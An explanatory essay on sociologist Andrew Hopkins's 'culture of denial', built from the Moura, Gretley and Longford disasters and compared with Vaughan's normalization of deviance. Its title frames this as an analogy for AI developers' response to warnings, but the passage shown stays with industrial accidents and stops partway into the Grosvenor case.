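# Andrew Hopkins's "culture of denial" and how AI developers respond to warnings

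## What Hopkins meant by a culture of denial

"Culture of denial" is the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins's term for a set of shared beliefs that leads managers to discount the possibility of disaster and dismiss signs of it. Hopkins developed the idea at the end of the 1990s to explain a pattern in industrial accidents at coal mines and a gas plant, where work had continued despite signs of danger. Applying the term to AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, is an analogy, and how good it is depends on exactly what Hopkins meant.

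Hopkins, an emeritus professor at the Australian National University, first approached disasters as corporate crimes. In 1979 an explosion killed 14 men at the Appin coal mine south of Sydney. As Hopkins recalls in *What led Professor Andrew Hopkins to write?*, he was outraged that nobody was prosecuted despite violations of the law, and he wrote an article called "Crime without Punishment". His approach changed with the disaster at Moura, where the official inquiry made so much material public that he could study the accident as an organizational failure as well as a corporate crime. He has worked that way ever since.

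Three accidents are important to the idea of a culture of denial. On 7 August 1994 an explosion in an underground coal mine at Moura in Queensland killed 11 of the 21 miners at work there, according to Judith Ann Chapman. On 14 November 1996 miners at the Gretley colliery in New South Wales cut into the flooded workings of an abandoned mine, and the water that rushed in drowned four of them, according to International Coal News' *Individuals pay heavy price*. On 25 September 1998 a vessel fractured at Esso's gas plant at Longford in Victoria, and the explosions and fire killed two employees and injured eight, according to IChemE's *The Long View on Longford* (2018).

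Hopkins wrote about Moura first, in the book *Managing Major Hazards* (1999), where he described an organization "systematically inattentive to the potential for errors". Two journal papers, published in 1999 and 2000, set out the culture of denial. By the time they appeared, a union officer, Yossi Berger, had noticed that the causes of Longford closely resembled those at Moura and had involved Hopkins in the Royal Commission on the accident, where he served as an expert witness. That work led to *Lessons from Longford* (2000), in which Hopkins grouped the failure to heed warning signs with poor communication, deficient auditing and a failure to learn from past experience.

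### The argument from Moura

Hopkins (1999), in *Counteracting the cultural causes of disaster*, started from a premise he considered widely accepted, that warning signs precede disasters and people ignore or discount them. A warning sign here is an observation or report, available before an accident, that should have prompted someone to check for danger. The premise goes back to the British sociologist Barry Turner, who examined 85 "man-made disasters" and found unheeded warnings before all of them, as John Downer explains in Downer and Power's *Special Issue on Close Calls, Near Misses and Early Warnings* (2010). Quinlan (2016) likewise lists the failure to heed clear warnings as a recurring pathway to mine disasters, citing evidence of heating at Moura and abnormal water at Gretley among his examples.

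Both collections contain only disasters. They show that there were signs to notice, but not how often similar signs appeared elsewhere without a disaster following. Readers therefore can't tell from them how alarming any one sign should have looked at the time.

The second premise is that people discount the signs for cultural reasons. This is more contestable than the first, since there are simpler explanations, such as carelessness or a message that went astray. Hopkins supported it with two findings about Moura. One was a hierarchy of knowledge, in which people at the mine valued personal experience most and systematically discounted what others reported. The other was the culture of denial itself, an elaborate set of beliefs that "it couldn't happen here".

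The hierarchy of knowledge ranks information by its source, so managers give more weight to what they have seen in person than to reports, whatever the subject. The culture of denial leads managers to discount any suggestion of disaster, even one based on their own observation, because they already believe disaster is out of the question.

The belief that it couldn't happen here and the hierarchy of knowledge would strengthen each other. A major hazard can kill many people at once but strikes so rarely that most managers have never witnessed one. A manager who trusts personal experience above all will therefore find, year after year, that experience confirms the belief. The evidence against it comes from other people's reports and accounts of accidents at other mines, which rank lowest in the hierarchy of knowledge. And a manager who is already sure that no explosion is coming has little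 reason to look for signs of danger.

Hopkins's next paper, *A culture of denial* (2000), compared the explosion at Moura with the flood at Gretley and identified a culture of denial at both mines. He defined it, in the form that has lasted, as a series of beliefs that made managers "discount the possibility of disaster" and dismiss the signs that one was coming. Because Gretley was a flood, the physics of methane can't explain the denial at both mines. But the comparison covers only two mines in one country's coal industry, both already known to have ended in disaster.

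Later Hopkins broke the general belief into more specific ones. Future Media Training's *A Culture of Safety*, a course that he helped to develop from his book *Safety, Culture and Risk*, has participants look for four ways of dismissing a warning:

- The sign is ambiguous, so an innocent reading is available.
- The sign is intermittent, so it seems to have gone away.
- People have come to regard the sign as normal, a process close to what the American sociologist Diane Vaughan calls normalization of deviance.
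- The onus of proof lies on whoever believes there is danger, and not on whoever believes there is none.

The course adds groupthink, the tendency of a close group to settle on a shared view and stop testing it. People can reason in these ways without believing that disaster is impossible. A manager can accept that mines explode and still find a respectable reason to dismiss each warning sign.

### A property of groups

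Hopkins thinks culture belongs to groups, not individuals. In *The Use and Abuse of "Culture"* (2018), he notes that companies trying to improve their culture often try to change minds one at a time. He quotes the safety adviser of a large firm who wanted employees to hold safety as a core personal value, at home as well as at work. But a person's attitude to risk changes with the group. Someone can be cautious at the factory and, an hour later, join a hang-gliding club whose members admire flying close to the limit. Hopkins therefore says that anyone who speaks of a culture must specify whose it is, and in his definition of the culture of denial, the group is management.

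Hopkins uses "culture" to mean "the way we do things around here", a group's collective practices together with the sense that they are the right ones. Whether a practice belongs to the culture depends on how others react when someone breaches it. In a talk also called *The use and abuse of culture* (2018), he said that a manager at one company's headquarters offered to carry one of his bags downstairs so that he could hold the handrail. On his own campus, signs tell cyclists to dismount, but nobody does and nothing happens, so dismounting is not part of the culture there, even if the university wants it to be.

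This definition does not quite match the earlier papers, which described beliefs. Hopkins regards the choice between values and practices as one of emphasis, since a practice that people enforce on each other involves shared assumptions. But under this definition, what managers routinely do with a report of danger is better evidence of denial than what they would say about safety in a questionnaire.

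The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people in March 2005, shows why a culture of denial should be studied in the group rather than in individual minds. The refinery had a manager for process safety, the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions. As Hopkins relates in his article for Downer and Power, he understood what the site's earlier close calls meant and had co-written an article on the lessons of another BP accident. But he did not report to the head of the site, and his requests for process safety to be represented in management meetings failed. His knowledge did not change how the group handled warnings. Training many people did not help either. A few months before the explosion, BP ran workshops on spotting weak signals of danger, and staff reported them, but Hopkins found that the company had allocated no extra resources for responding to the reports.

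On this view, carelessness explains little. Esso blamed the Longford accident on an operator, but a judge later held that the operator had "acted properly, responsibly and indeed bravely". *Safety and accident analysis* (2019), a commentary on Hopkins's Longford book, reports that he looked instead at training, operating plans, hazard analysis and technical expertise on site, which are the responsibility of owners and managers. The parties to the Royal Commission were also selective about which causes they named. *An AcciMap of the Esso Australia Gas Plant Explosion* (Hopkins, 2003) identifies three principles behind their choices: self-interest, accident prevention and legal liability. Hopkins's own principle is plainly prevention. It doesn't excuse an organization's leaders, because he holds that its structures reflect their priorities.

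### Ignorance, lying and suppression

A manager can fail to act on a danger without being in denial, because sometimes there was no warning sign to dismiss. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that trivial events in complex technologies can combine in ways that no engineer could anticipate. Hopkins thinks such cases matter less than Perrow supposed, because people can identify a hazard, such as a reactor losing its coolant, without foreseeing the chain of events that would lead to it.

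The Longford explosion is hard to classify as a case of either ignorance or denial. Prosecutors presented no evidence that Esso knew of the problem that led to it. But a month earlier, the plant had gone through a very similar series of unexplained cold temperatures and leaks. Hopkins notes in *A Corporate Dilemma*, a working paper on safety and the law, that nobody reported or analysed these events because they had done no harm. Esso remained ignorant despite this warning because it assumed that an upset without consequences needs no explanation.

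A liar knows of the danger and says there is none, whereas people in a culture of denial believe what they say. Hopkins drew attention to this sincerity in his study of the 2020 explosion at the Grosvenor coal mine in Queensland, quoted in SafetyAtWorkBlog's *Grosvenor Fire Case Study* (2023). Senior managers at the owner, Anglo American, believed that they never sacrificed safety to production, but the Board of Inquiry found that the mine consistently produced coal faster than its drainage system could handle the methane released. Hopkins asks how the managers could have believed this, without accusing them of bad faith.

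Suppression, the deliberate hiding of safety information, takes more explaining, because companies can have a reason for it. In *A Corporate Dilemma* Hopkins describes the choice. A company can gather all the information it can about its own failings and learn from it, or it can keep such information off paper so that, after an accident, no court can find that it knew and did nothing. Lawyers call what the second company fears "guilty knowledge". He finds three ways in which the fear damages learning:

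- It discourages reporting. A former Esso employee said that the company had advised staff to put nothing in an email that might later count against it.
- It softens internal audits, whose writers learn to call defects "challenges" or "improvement opportunities".
- It keeps frank reports secret from the people who supplied the facts. Hopkins had this experience himself at a BHP Billiton plant, where management never passed his findings back to the workforce and some employees became reluctant to help a later inquiry.

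Hopkins argues that in Australia the fear is misplaced. Esso was fined A$2 million, then a national record, without any proof of guilty knowledge; its failure to find the hazard was close to being the offence itself. The court based injured workers' compensation on the harm they had suffered, not on the company's culpability. The accident's other consequences also cost far more than the legal ones: A$200 million in lost sales, A$100 million to restore the gas flow and A$350 million to reduce risks at the site. This is one heavily litigated case under one country's law. In the United States, as Hopkins acknowledges, the heaviest workplace safety penalties are for "willful" violations and workers can sue for punitive damages, so a company there has more reason to worry. He also grants that concealment sometimes succeeds, at least initially.

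People who suppress a warning have recognized it as one. An instruction to keep a leak out of an email makes sense only if the leak looks like evidence of danger, or will look like it to a judge. In a culture of denial, the report can sit in an open file because nobody thinks it means much. Suppression and denial can still reinforce each other. Hopkins points out that when an auditor writes "improvement opportunity" for legal reasons, the phrase makes the problem seem less urgent to later readers, and those readers may then sincerely dismiss the danger. After an accident, only evidence from before it can show whether a warning was suppressed or denied, because a manager who hid a warning has every reason to claim never to have believed it.

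### Whether "culture" explains anything

Saying that managers dismissed warnings because they had a culture of dismissing warnings seems circular. The same objection applies to most talk of safety culture, and Hopkins has come to share much of it. He would like to banish the term "safety culture" from the language.

Hopkins treats culture first as a description. People said Texas City had a culture of "casual compliance", meaning that staff followed rules when it suited them. Hopkins argues that this is worse than useless as an explanation of the explosion, because calling a culture the root cause ends the inquiry and invites blame. As a description, it groups scattered behaviour under one heading and so prompts people to ask why the group behaves like that. The answers then lie in incentives, supervision or badly written procedures.

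His account of the warnings at Texas City follows this pattern. In the ten years before the explosion, the same tower released vapour clouds at or near ground level six times. Investigators looked into each release, but none questioned the basic design or system of operation. Writing for Downer and Power, Hopkins attributes this partly to senior managers' performance agreements, which measured safety by workforce injuries, and to a 25 per cent cut in operating costs. He also points to safety experts' lack of authority over site managers and to a chief executive whom colleagues thought unreceptive to bad news. One can establish each of these facts without first knowing that anyone ignored a warning, so the explanation is not circular.

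Hopkins's early papers spoke of cultural causes of disaster. The reply weakens that claim, because on his later view a culture of denial itself needs a cause. The culture can still help explain how individuals behave. A new worker who sees colleagues scoff at safety harnesses will probably stop wearing one, and the group's norm, which existed before the worker arrived, explains that. A new manager could learn to dismiss gas readings in the same way.

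Citing a norm to explain a lapse only relabels the lapse unless there is independent evidence for the norm. Hopkins's best example is a fatal rail crash near Sydney in 1999. An inquiry found that a culture of punctuality had encouraged drivers to speed. The evidence for that culture was that senior managers received figures on late trains twice a day and supervisors interrogated drivers who lost time. Denial is harder to document because it consists largely of things that people did not do. As Hopkins explains in *Studying organisational cultures and their effects on safety*, he usually works from material that inquiries collect after major accidents. Investigators in those inquiries look for missed warnings because they already know that an accident followed.

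## How danger signs were explained away at Moura, Gretley and Longford

### Moura: a smell of tar

Some coal oxidizes in air and warms up, and where the heat cannot escape, the coal may become hot enough to ignite methane. Miners call this a heating. Windridge, Parkin and colleagues conducted the official inquiry into the explosion that killed 11 men at Moura on 7 August 1994, led by the mining warden. *Report on an Accident at Moura No 2 Underground Mine* concluded that a heating in one area, 512 Panel, set off the explosion. Nobody could go back into the mine, so this conclusion rests on gas readings and testimony, but expert evidence put the probability that the explosion began in 512 Panel at close to 99.5 per cent.

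The signs they collected span seven weeks. Deputies are the officials who inspect a section of the mine each shift, and undermanagers are their superiors.

| Date (1994) | Sign | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 17 June | McCamley, an undermanager, noticed a slight tar smell | He left it out of his shift report, and nobody confirmed that he had told his superiors |
| 24 June | Robertson, a deputy, recorded a strong "benzene" type smell | No undermanager countersigned the report, and every other official who testified denied knowing of it |
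| 22 July | Bryon, a deputy, measured 8 parts per million of carbon monoxide where the fixed monitor showed about 6 | A party took new readings of about 5 and treated the first as an anomaly |
| 2–6 August | The monitor raised four alarms as carbon monoxide passed 7 and then 8 parts per million | The alarms generally went unacknowledged for hours, and someone unknown reset the alarm level |
| 5 August | Caddell, a deputy, recorded a strong tar smell in the panel's main return airway | Apparently nobody went back to the spot |
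| 6 August | Klease, a deputy, saw a haze and noticed a benzene smell | Managers brought forward the sealing of the panel |

Everyone at Moura must have known that local mines could explode. An explosion at the nearby Kianga mine had killed 13 men in 1975, after a heating, and another had killed 12 at the adjacent Moura No 4 in 1986. But managers believed they had heatings under control, mainly because they worked quickly. They presumed that the coal needed at least six months' exposure to air before it could begin to heat, and they planned to extract and seal the panel well within that time. The idea came partly from the report on Kianga, so a lesson from an earlier disaster helped reassure managers before this one.

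Extraction ran from 29 April to 5 August, well within the six-month limit. But miners had been cutting roadways in the panel since November 1993, so the coal they exposed first had passed the limit by May. Windridge and colleagues also objected to the limit itself, because the true period is hard to determine and depends on mining methods, which kept changing at Moura.

Two more beliefs led people at the mine to dismiss warning signs as they appeared. Many thought that a real heating would produce an exponential rise in carbon monoxide, so a slow, steady rise could not mean trouble. None of them could say where they had learned this. Reed, a former manager, told the inquiry that there had been an exponential rise in 1986 and that anyone who waited for one would act too late. People also expected the smell of a heating to persist. They attributed fleeting smells to roof-bolt resin or old oil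 cans, although Reed had brought back notes from a 1989 seminar that described a faint, fleeting smell as often the first sign.

A rise of two parts per million looked trivial to managers who watched the concentration of carbon monoxide. The alternative was to calculate the panel's "make", the volume of the gas it gave off each minute, by multiplying the concentration by the airflow. About 40 cubic metres of air passed the monitoring point every second, or 2.4 million litres a minute, so each extra part per million meant another 2.4 litres of carbon monoxide a minute. In a standard manual, 10 litres a minute called for investigation and 20 indicated considerable danger, though one of its authors told the inquiry that these figures were only a guide.

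After 22 July deputies took fresh readings on every shift, but by 26 July nobody was using them to calculate the make. Calculations done after the explosion from the later readings put it between 16.6 and 21 litres a minute, up from about 14. Even that rise would not have proved there was a heating, since harmless oxidation across a large area can produce the same figure. An inspection might have revealed more, and the panel's designers had left a route open for one.

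The inquiry found that by the final weekend people at the mine suspected a heating and sealed the panel urgently to control it. Mason, the undermanager in charge, and Squires, a shift undermanager, disputed this and called the sealing a precaution. But a contractor who died in the explosion had written in his diary that Mason called him in because of "concerns over heating". Methane builds up in a sealed panel, and above 5 per cent the mixture can explode. Managers knew that 512 Panel would probably reach that point during Sunday's night shift. The mine had usually kept people working underground while sealed panels passed through the explosive range, and it did so again. When Squires asked how to raise the matter with the crew, Mason replied, in essence, that if nobody else expressed concern, Squires shouldn't either.

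Windridge and colleagues attributed much of this to poor knowledge and worse communication, and found that no one person ever had all the facts. Hopkins put more weight on beliefs, and the evidence supports him better for some signs than for others. Reports of the two smells in June apparently never reached anyone who assessed them, which suggests that the reporting system was broken. Reports of the 22 July reading and the 5 August smell did reach people with authority, who had an explanation or a remedy ready.

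Hopkins's hierarchy of knowledge fits the evidence less well. Managers discounted other people's reports of danger but accepted second-hand reassurance. Before starting the job, Schaus, the mine's registered manager, heard over dinner that extracting panels quickly kept heatings under control. The inquiry criticized managers for relying on one another's opinions, which had little observation or data behind them.

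### Gretley: water in a dry panel

The flood at Gretley on 14 November 1996 began with a misread plan. *Report of a formal investigation*, Staunton's findings for a court of inquiry, traced the error to the state's Department of Mineral Resources. The Department held an old plan of the abandoned Young Wallsend Colliery, drawn in red and black without a key. Someone there took the colours for two coal seams and drew a separate sheet for each. In fact, almost all the workings were in the seam that Gretley was mining, and the red workings reached more than 100 metres beyond the black. Gretley's surveyor relied on the Department's sheets, so the mine's plan left out the nearest part of the flooded old mine.

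Successive managers trusted this plan. They assumed that old plans were accurate to within a few metres and that a safety rule requiring mines to drill ahead within 50 metres of old workings would cover any error. Past inrushes in New South Wales gave this view some support, since the plan errors behind them had never exceeded 26 metres. But a future error could be larger, and those inrushes involved other plans. This plan was an unsigned copy, with no survey books to verify it and no indication that it was up to date. Staunton rejected the argument, citing experience overseas and American guidance that a mine should rely on the 50-metre margin only when it has good reason to trust the plan.

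The same confidence shaped the choice of safeguard. The company was draining another abandoned mine nearby, which held 500 megalitres of water and had reliable plans. But it did not drain the 25 megalitres in Young Wallsend, and relied instead on a barrier of coal whose width it had calculated from the faulty plan.

Water began to appear in 50/51 Panel, one of the driest parts of a wet mine, about two weeks before the flood. McLean, a deputy, reported it in writing on 1 November. On 4 November another deputy told Alston, the undermanager in charge, about the water, and McLean spoke to the mine manager, Porteous, during a government inspector's visit. Porteous himself recalled McLean asking, "We are not close to the old mine are we?" Porteous replied that it was about 200 metres away.

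That distance came from the plan. McLean had asked whether the water meant that the old mine was closer than the plan indicated, and Porteous answered by citing the plan. That reasoning would have led to the same answer however much water there was. Porteous went to look at the water, but nobody monitored it to find out where it was coming from.

That day Pritchard, an undermanager, urged Alston to drill ahead, and Robinson, the mine surveyor, telephoned the Mine Subsidence Board for plans. Staunton found that the Board had probably supplied the original two-colour plan. Robinson satisfied himself that the old mine was in the right place but checked no further, and the error was in how far its workings extended. On 5 November miners broke through to where the water had collected and it drained away, which removed the visible reason for concern. The mine planned to drill ahead but had not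 done so by 14 November.

On 13 November McLean reported a "considerable amount of water seepage" at the coal face. He handed the report to Coffey, the day-shift undermanager, shortly after 3 pm. Coffey measured the distance to the old mine on the plan, got 130 metres, and questioned McLean for about two minutes. Shacklady, the undermanager taking over, heard the conversation and asked about drilling ahead. In Staunton's view, McLean must have said something to soften his report but did not withdraw it. Neither undermanager went to look at the face or told Pritchard, who was by then in charge and would run the night shift. When that shift began, the flooded workings were 7 or 8 metres from the face. The miners broke into them at about 5.30 the next morning, and four men drowned.

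Checking would have been easy. No production was planned before midnight, so someone could have watched whether water kept coming while the machinery was idle. A short borehole ahead of the face would probably have settled the question. Hegarty, the afternoon deputy, saw a trickle with no obvious source that continued throughout his shift. He had read McLean's report but did not mention water in his own.

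Staunton examined who had failed in their duties. The culture of denial is Hopkins's interpretation, and he attributes it to management. If there was such a culture, Staunton's findings suggest that it extended well beyond Gretley's managers and included their regulator. Surveyors across the industry trusted certified plans, and so did the Department's Chief Inspector, whose officers approved the mining without examining whether the plan was reliable.

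### Longford: ice on the pipes

At the Longford gas plant, a stream of warm oil kept parts of the equipment from getting too cold. On 25 September 1998 the oil pumps failed, a metal heat exchanger became cold and brittle, and operators then restarted the warm oil. The exchanger fractured, and the escaping gas ignited and killed two men. The plant had also lost its warm oil a month earlier, and ice had formed on pipes that were normally too hot to touch.

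Nobody reported the ice in the incident reporting system, which Esso used for events that caused or could have caused lost-time injuries, meaning injuries that keep a worker off the job. Hopkins argues that if someone had reported it, Esso would have investigated and trained operators in what to do when the warm oil stopped flowing, and the operators would not have restarted the flow.

Esso measured safety by its lost-time injury rate, which it had reduced almost to zero. This rate mostly reflects slips, trips and falls, which are common enough for improvements to show from year to year. A major hazard doesn't affect the rate until it causes an accident, so the rate can fall while the danger of an explosion grows. At Moura the rate fell from 153 to 71 in the four years before the explosion. At Longford the focus on lost-time injuries also affected repairs. A valve critical to the plant's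 safety stayed broken for two weeks because its failure seemed unlikely to cause an ordinary injury. Operators had to work a bypass valve by hand instead, and a mistake with that valve started the accident.

In his causal diagram of Longford, Hopkins arranges the causes on five levels, from physical events at the bottom through the organization, the parent company and government to society at the top. An arrow means that without the first event or condition, the second would not have occurred. Market pressure sits at the top, and he traces its effects through cost-cutting:

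- Esso moved its engineers off the site in 1992, so nobody was there to warn operators against restarting the warm oil.
- It let a backlog of maintenance build up.
- It indefinitely postponed a systematic hazard study of the plant that exploded. Hopkins thinks the study would have identified the danger.

Exxon, the parent company, left such decisions to Esso, and its auditors did not notice that upsets in the plant were going unreported. The law did not require Esso to show that it had found and controlled its major hazards.

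Hopkins concedes that claims about what would otherwise have happened are speculative. His description of the market as the ultimate cause is also less informative than his account of the more immediate causes, because many companies face cost pressure and Esso had carried out the hazard study at the site's other two gas plants. The Royal Commission instead emphasized the lack of training and procedures, which it called the "real causes". Hopkins attributes this choice to the Commission's task of deciding whether Esso had broken the law.

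In this account Hopkins describes a focus on lost-time injuries rather than a culture of denial, and this narrower description fits the evidence better. He does not describe anyone hearing about the ice and explaining it away. The reporting system did not cover it, so the failure was in collecting warnings. The postponed hazard study is closer to denial, but the company postponed it because of cost, and a company can do that without believing there are no hazards to find.

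### Hindsight

Gretley's owners told the court that the mine was wet, that the reported water was not unusual and that it looked like a sign of disaster only in hindsight. This objection has some force, because Staunton acknowledged that the signs were subtle. McLean also saw no immediate danger on 13 November, since he let his crew advance the face by another 12 metres.

In reply, the court pointed out that three people had connected the water with the old workings before the flood, while there was still time to check. McLean asked about the old mine, Coffey turned to the plan and Shacklady asked about drilling. Staunton held that any inflow near abandoned workings should count as a danger signal, however far away the plan shows them to be.

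Moura's inquiry also had to allow for hindsight, so Windridge and colleagues gave more weight to smells recorded before the explosion than to those witnesses remembered later. They thought the earlier records would have firmly indicated a problem if anyone had put them together. Reed had once sealed another panel at the mine as a precaution when its carbon monoxide make reached 12 litres a minute, and he told Schaus so when handing over the job. By mid-July, 512 Panel was giving off about 14 litres a minute, and nobody reassessed the danger.

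The objection came up again in 2004, when a court convicted two companies and three individuals over Gretley. The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry complained that the law now expected people to "foresee the unforeseeable". Hopkins (2005), in *An Evaluation of Certain Criticisms of the NSW OHS Act*, agreed in part. He wrote that ordinary managers and surveyors would probably have accepted the Department's plans, so it seemed unfair to punish those at Gretley for doing the same. But in the days just before the flood, he argued, the risk was "not only reasonably foreseeable, it was foreseen". He thought the prosecution should have concentrated on those days, as the inquiry had.

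"Foreseen" is a little strong for men who suspected that a plan might be wrong, but his division of the story holds up. A manager who shares his industry's mistaken trust in old plans is in denial only when someone gives him a reason to doubt a plan and he answers by citing that plan. Whether the managers deserved punishment is a separate matter. In a companion paper, *The Gretley coal mine disaster*, Hopkins distinguishes whether punishment deters, which researchers can measure, from whether it is morally deserved, which they can't.

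### A test drawn from these cases

The three accidents suggest that denial can be told apart from the reasonable rejection of a false alarm by how people handled the warning, since they could not yet know how things would turn out. This test is not Hopkins's own. All three cases ended in deaths, so they can't show how often managers who were right that there was no danger would fail it.

1. **Did the warning reach someone who could act on it?** The ice at Longford never entered the reporting system. Where that happens, the fault lies in collecting warnings, and there may have been no denial at all.
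2. **Did the reason for rejecting it depend on the thing in doubt?** Porteous's 200 metres came from the plan that the water called into question, which is strong evidence of denial.
3. **Did anyone make a check that could have revealed the danger?** At Moura on 22 July a party went into the panel and took new readings. Taken alone, that looks like a reasonable rejection. Coffey only measured the plan.
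4. **Did people think again when the sign came back?** Moura's deputies kept taking readings that nobody used, and on 13 November McLean's new report met the same answer as his question nine days earlier.

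## How denial differs from Vaughan's normalization of deviance, and what each calls for

People can check a warning sign carefully and repeatedly and still end up accepting a danger. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that this had happened at NASA before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket, and hot gas burned through. Normalization of deviance is Vaughan's term for how a group gradually comes to accept an anomaly it first saw as a sign of danger.

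### Engineers who followed the rules

Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the disaster was a mistake, not misconduct. She had been looking for a case of misconduct by an organization that did not seek profit, and Challenger seemed to be one because a presidential commission had concluded that NASA managers broke safety rules, apparently to keep to the launch schedule. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how she studied the three most controversial violations closely and discovered, in the project's 13th month, that all three actions had complied with NASA's rules. She then started again and reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985.

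In *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, Vaughan (1997) explains the process to wildland firefighters. The shuttle engineers had expected no damage to the O-rings. When a shuttle came back with damaged ones, they and their managers analysed the damage and judged it acceptable, because a second O-ring would hold if the first failed. Vaughan considers this first decision the critical one because it set a precedent for the next. The group then accepted more and more risk, in steps that each looked unremarkable. The engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol who opposed the final launch had recommended the earlier ones.

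The way the evidence arrived made this easier for the engineers. Flights without damage often followed a flight with damage, so a repair seemed to have worked. The worst damage before 1986 came after three nights at about 20°F, but the engineers had no proof that cold had caused it and did not expect such weather again. From mid-1985 every flight came back with eroded O-rings. By then the engineers had adopted a procedure that positioned the rings properly but increased erosion, so they took the erosion as confirmation that they understood the joint.

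Some of the engineers were growing worried by 1985, yet they kept recommending launches. Vaughan gives several reasons. In NASA's technical culture, arguments had to be quantitative, so a hunch was not enough. Funding from Congress depended on the launch schedule, so nobody could stop flying to run tests while the data looked good. And people who had followed every procedure felt they had done all they could for safety.

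The same standards applied on the night before the launch, when Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F. But their charts included data suggesting that the O-rings would hold at 30°F and showing trouble at 75°F. NASA managers attacked the argument, and four Thiokol managers withdrew the recommendation. Vaughan accepts that the schedule put pressure on everyone, but she denies that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

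In Vaughan's account of the Challenger disaster, the engineers kept to the safety protocols, and the "deviance" was in the seals, which did not perform as the design predicted. In Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she described an "institutionalised process of normalising signals of danger". Writers often use "normalization of deviance" more loosely, for rule-breaking that has become a habit. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains it as departures from safety protocols that become ingrained.

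### Four points of comparison

| | Culture of denial | Normalization of deviance |
|---|---|---|
| Do people first recognize the sign as a danger? | Usually not | Yes |
| What leads them to accept it? | A prior belief, which can answer even a first sign | Precedents that build up over repeated episodes |
| How do they reason? | From an assumption that nobody checks | Through formal analysis |
| Who discounts the sign? | Managers | Engineers and managers working together |

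The fourth difference is the weakest, because it partly reflects where each researcher looked. Hopkins included management in his definition, while Vaughan studied the records of the group that assessed the boosters.

The first difference is larger than the table suggests. No one in Vaughan's work group thought that disaster was impossible. The religious among them prayed before every launch, everyone felt sick with nerves as the countdown ended, and they had cancelled many launches before Challenger. They believed that this particular damage would not destroy a shuttle, and they could explain why. Vaughan describes NASA's top administrators, however, as taking success for granted, which is much closer to what Hopkins found at Moura. An organization can therefore have a culture of denial at the top and normalization of deviance among its engineers.

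Hopkins treats the two ideas as compatible. His safety course lists normalization as one way of dismissing a warning, and Future Media Training's *Professor Andrew Hopkins' Working Papers* notes that he used the official analysis of NASA's culture after the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, as an example of how to study organizations. Treating normalization as part of denial is convenient for teaching, but it groups engineers who analysed every damaged seal with a manager who never looked, though the engineers and the manager need different help.

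### Cases that fit badly

Gretley is a case of denial rather than normalization of deviance. The flood came 13 days after the first written report of water, which left little time for gradual acceptance. The mine manager relied on the plan from the start, citing it when he was first asked about the old workings. Errors in other mines' plans had turned out to be small over the years, which explains the belief that this plan was accurate. But nobody had examined water in this panel and formally accepted it, as normalization would require.

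Longford is harder to classify. Its operators had long worked with alarms sounding, and an excessive number of alarms contributed to the accident. This resembles Vaughan's process because a designer had already marked the alarms as signs of danger, they sounded repeatedly, and the people who grew used to them worked with the equipment every day. But Vaughan's process also involves analysis, and operators who stop noticing an alarm have not argued that it is safe. Habituation is a better word for this, and an engineering review of the kind NASA held might have corrected it.

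The Moura accident involved both patterns. Managers trusted the six-month limit without checking it, which is denial. They also kept people underground while a sealed panel filled with explosive gas. This was normalization of deviance, because the danger was familiar and they had come to accept it after a run of safe outcomes.

Normalization can turn into denial. After years of approvals, people believed by January 1986 that the boosters were an acceptable risk, and Vaughan found that they weighed the new warning about cold against that belief. An engineer who joins such a group late may learn its conclusion without seeing the analysis, and then holds an assumption like those at Moura. The group also put the burden of proof on whoever saw danger, which is one of the habits Hopkins's course teaches people to look for. Vaughan thinks that it was reasonable to demand quantitative evidence for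 a decision to launch, but that concern and hunches should have been enough for a decision not to.

Denial is less likely to turn into normalization than the reverse. A manager who dismisses a first warning sign and sees nothing go wrong has a precedent for dismissing the next one, but normalization in Vaughan's sense requires someone to have seen the danger first.

### Fixing the response in advance

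One answer to a culture of denial is to decide how to respond to warnings before they arrive. A chapter title in Hopkins's book on Moura refers to "the need to structure decision making". In a paper published the same year, he reported that the authorities had responded to the explosion by mandating hazard management systems that "force companies to attend to warnings". The main tool is the hazard management plan, a written plan that covers one major hazard and specifies which signs require which action.

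At Gretley such a plan could have required miners to stop and drill ahead whenever unexplained water appeared near old workings, regardless of how confident the manager was in the map. At Moura a plan could have required an inspection once the panel gave off 10 litres of carbon monoxide a minute.

Hopkins prefers this to persuasion because he thinks behaviour is easier to change than belief. Understanding Society's *Safety culture or safety behavior?* cites his example of seat belts, where campaigns had little effect on drivers but fines changed their behaviour. In a working paper that Future Media Training summarizes, he says that telling people to manage risk gives them little guidance when they have to decide, so companies should turn their risk assessments into rules where they can.

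Someone outside the company needs to enforce the plans. Hopkins favours the "safety case", under which the operator of a hazardous site must demonstrate to a regulator that it is controlling its major hazards. *Safety and accident analysis* contrasts this with self-regulation, which normally leaves a company to decide how to manage safety. The regulator needs enough expertise to judge the safety case. Hopkins said in an interview in *Legislation has been Transformed, Organisations not so much* (Kerin, 2024) that major accidents continue because companies spend too little on complying with their safety cases and regulators lack the resources to make them comply.

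Vaughan's research is a reason to be cautious about relying on rules. NASA's managers followed its procedures for deciding whether to launch Challenger, and the shuttle was still lost. A plan can name only the signs that its writers thought of. On the night before the launch, people applied the usual rules to a situation that those rules did not fit. Vaughan notes that the official remedy after the accident was to repair the technology, replace the responsible individuals and tighten the decision rules. It left alone the top officials whose promises to Congress had created the schedule pressure. In 2003 Columbia broke apart on re-entry after foam had damaged its wing during launch, and Columbia Magazine reports that the investigators' findings resembled those on Challenger.

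### Grosvenor: an explosion despite the plans

On 6 May 2020, methane exploded 390 metres underground at the Grosvenor coal mine in Queensland, and five workers suffered serious burns. By then Queensland required hazard management plans, and Grosvenor had plans for gas.

The mine had many warning signs. *Report Part II* of the official inquiry (Martin and Clough, 2021) examined 27 occasions in the previous ten months when methane had reached at least 2.5 per cent of the air, half the level at which it can explode. An earlier panel at the mine had produced 32 of these exceedances by May 2018, 60 per cent of Queensland's total.

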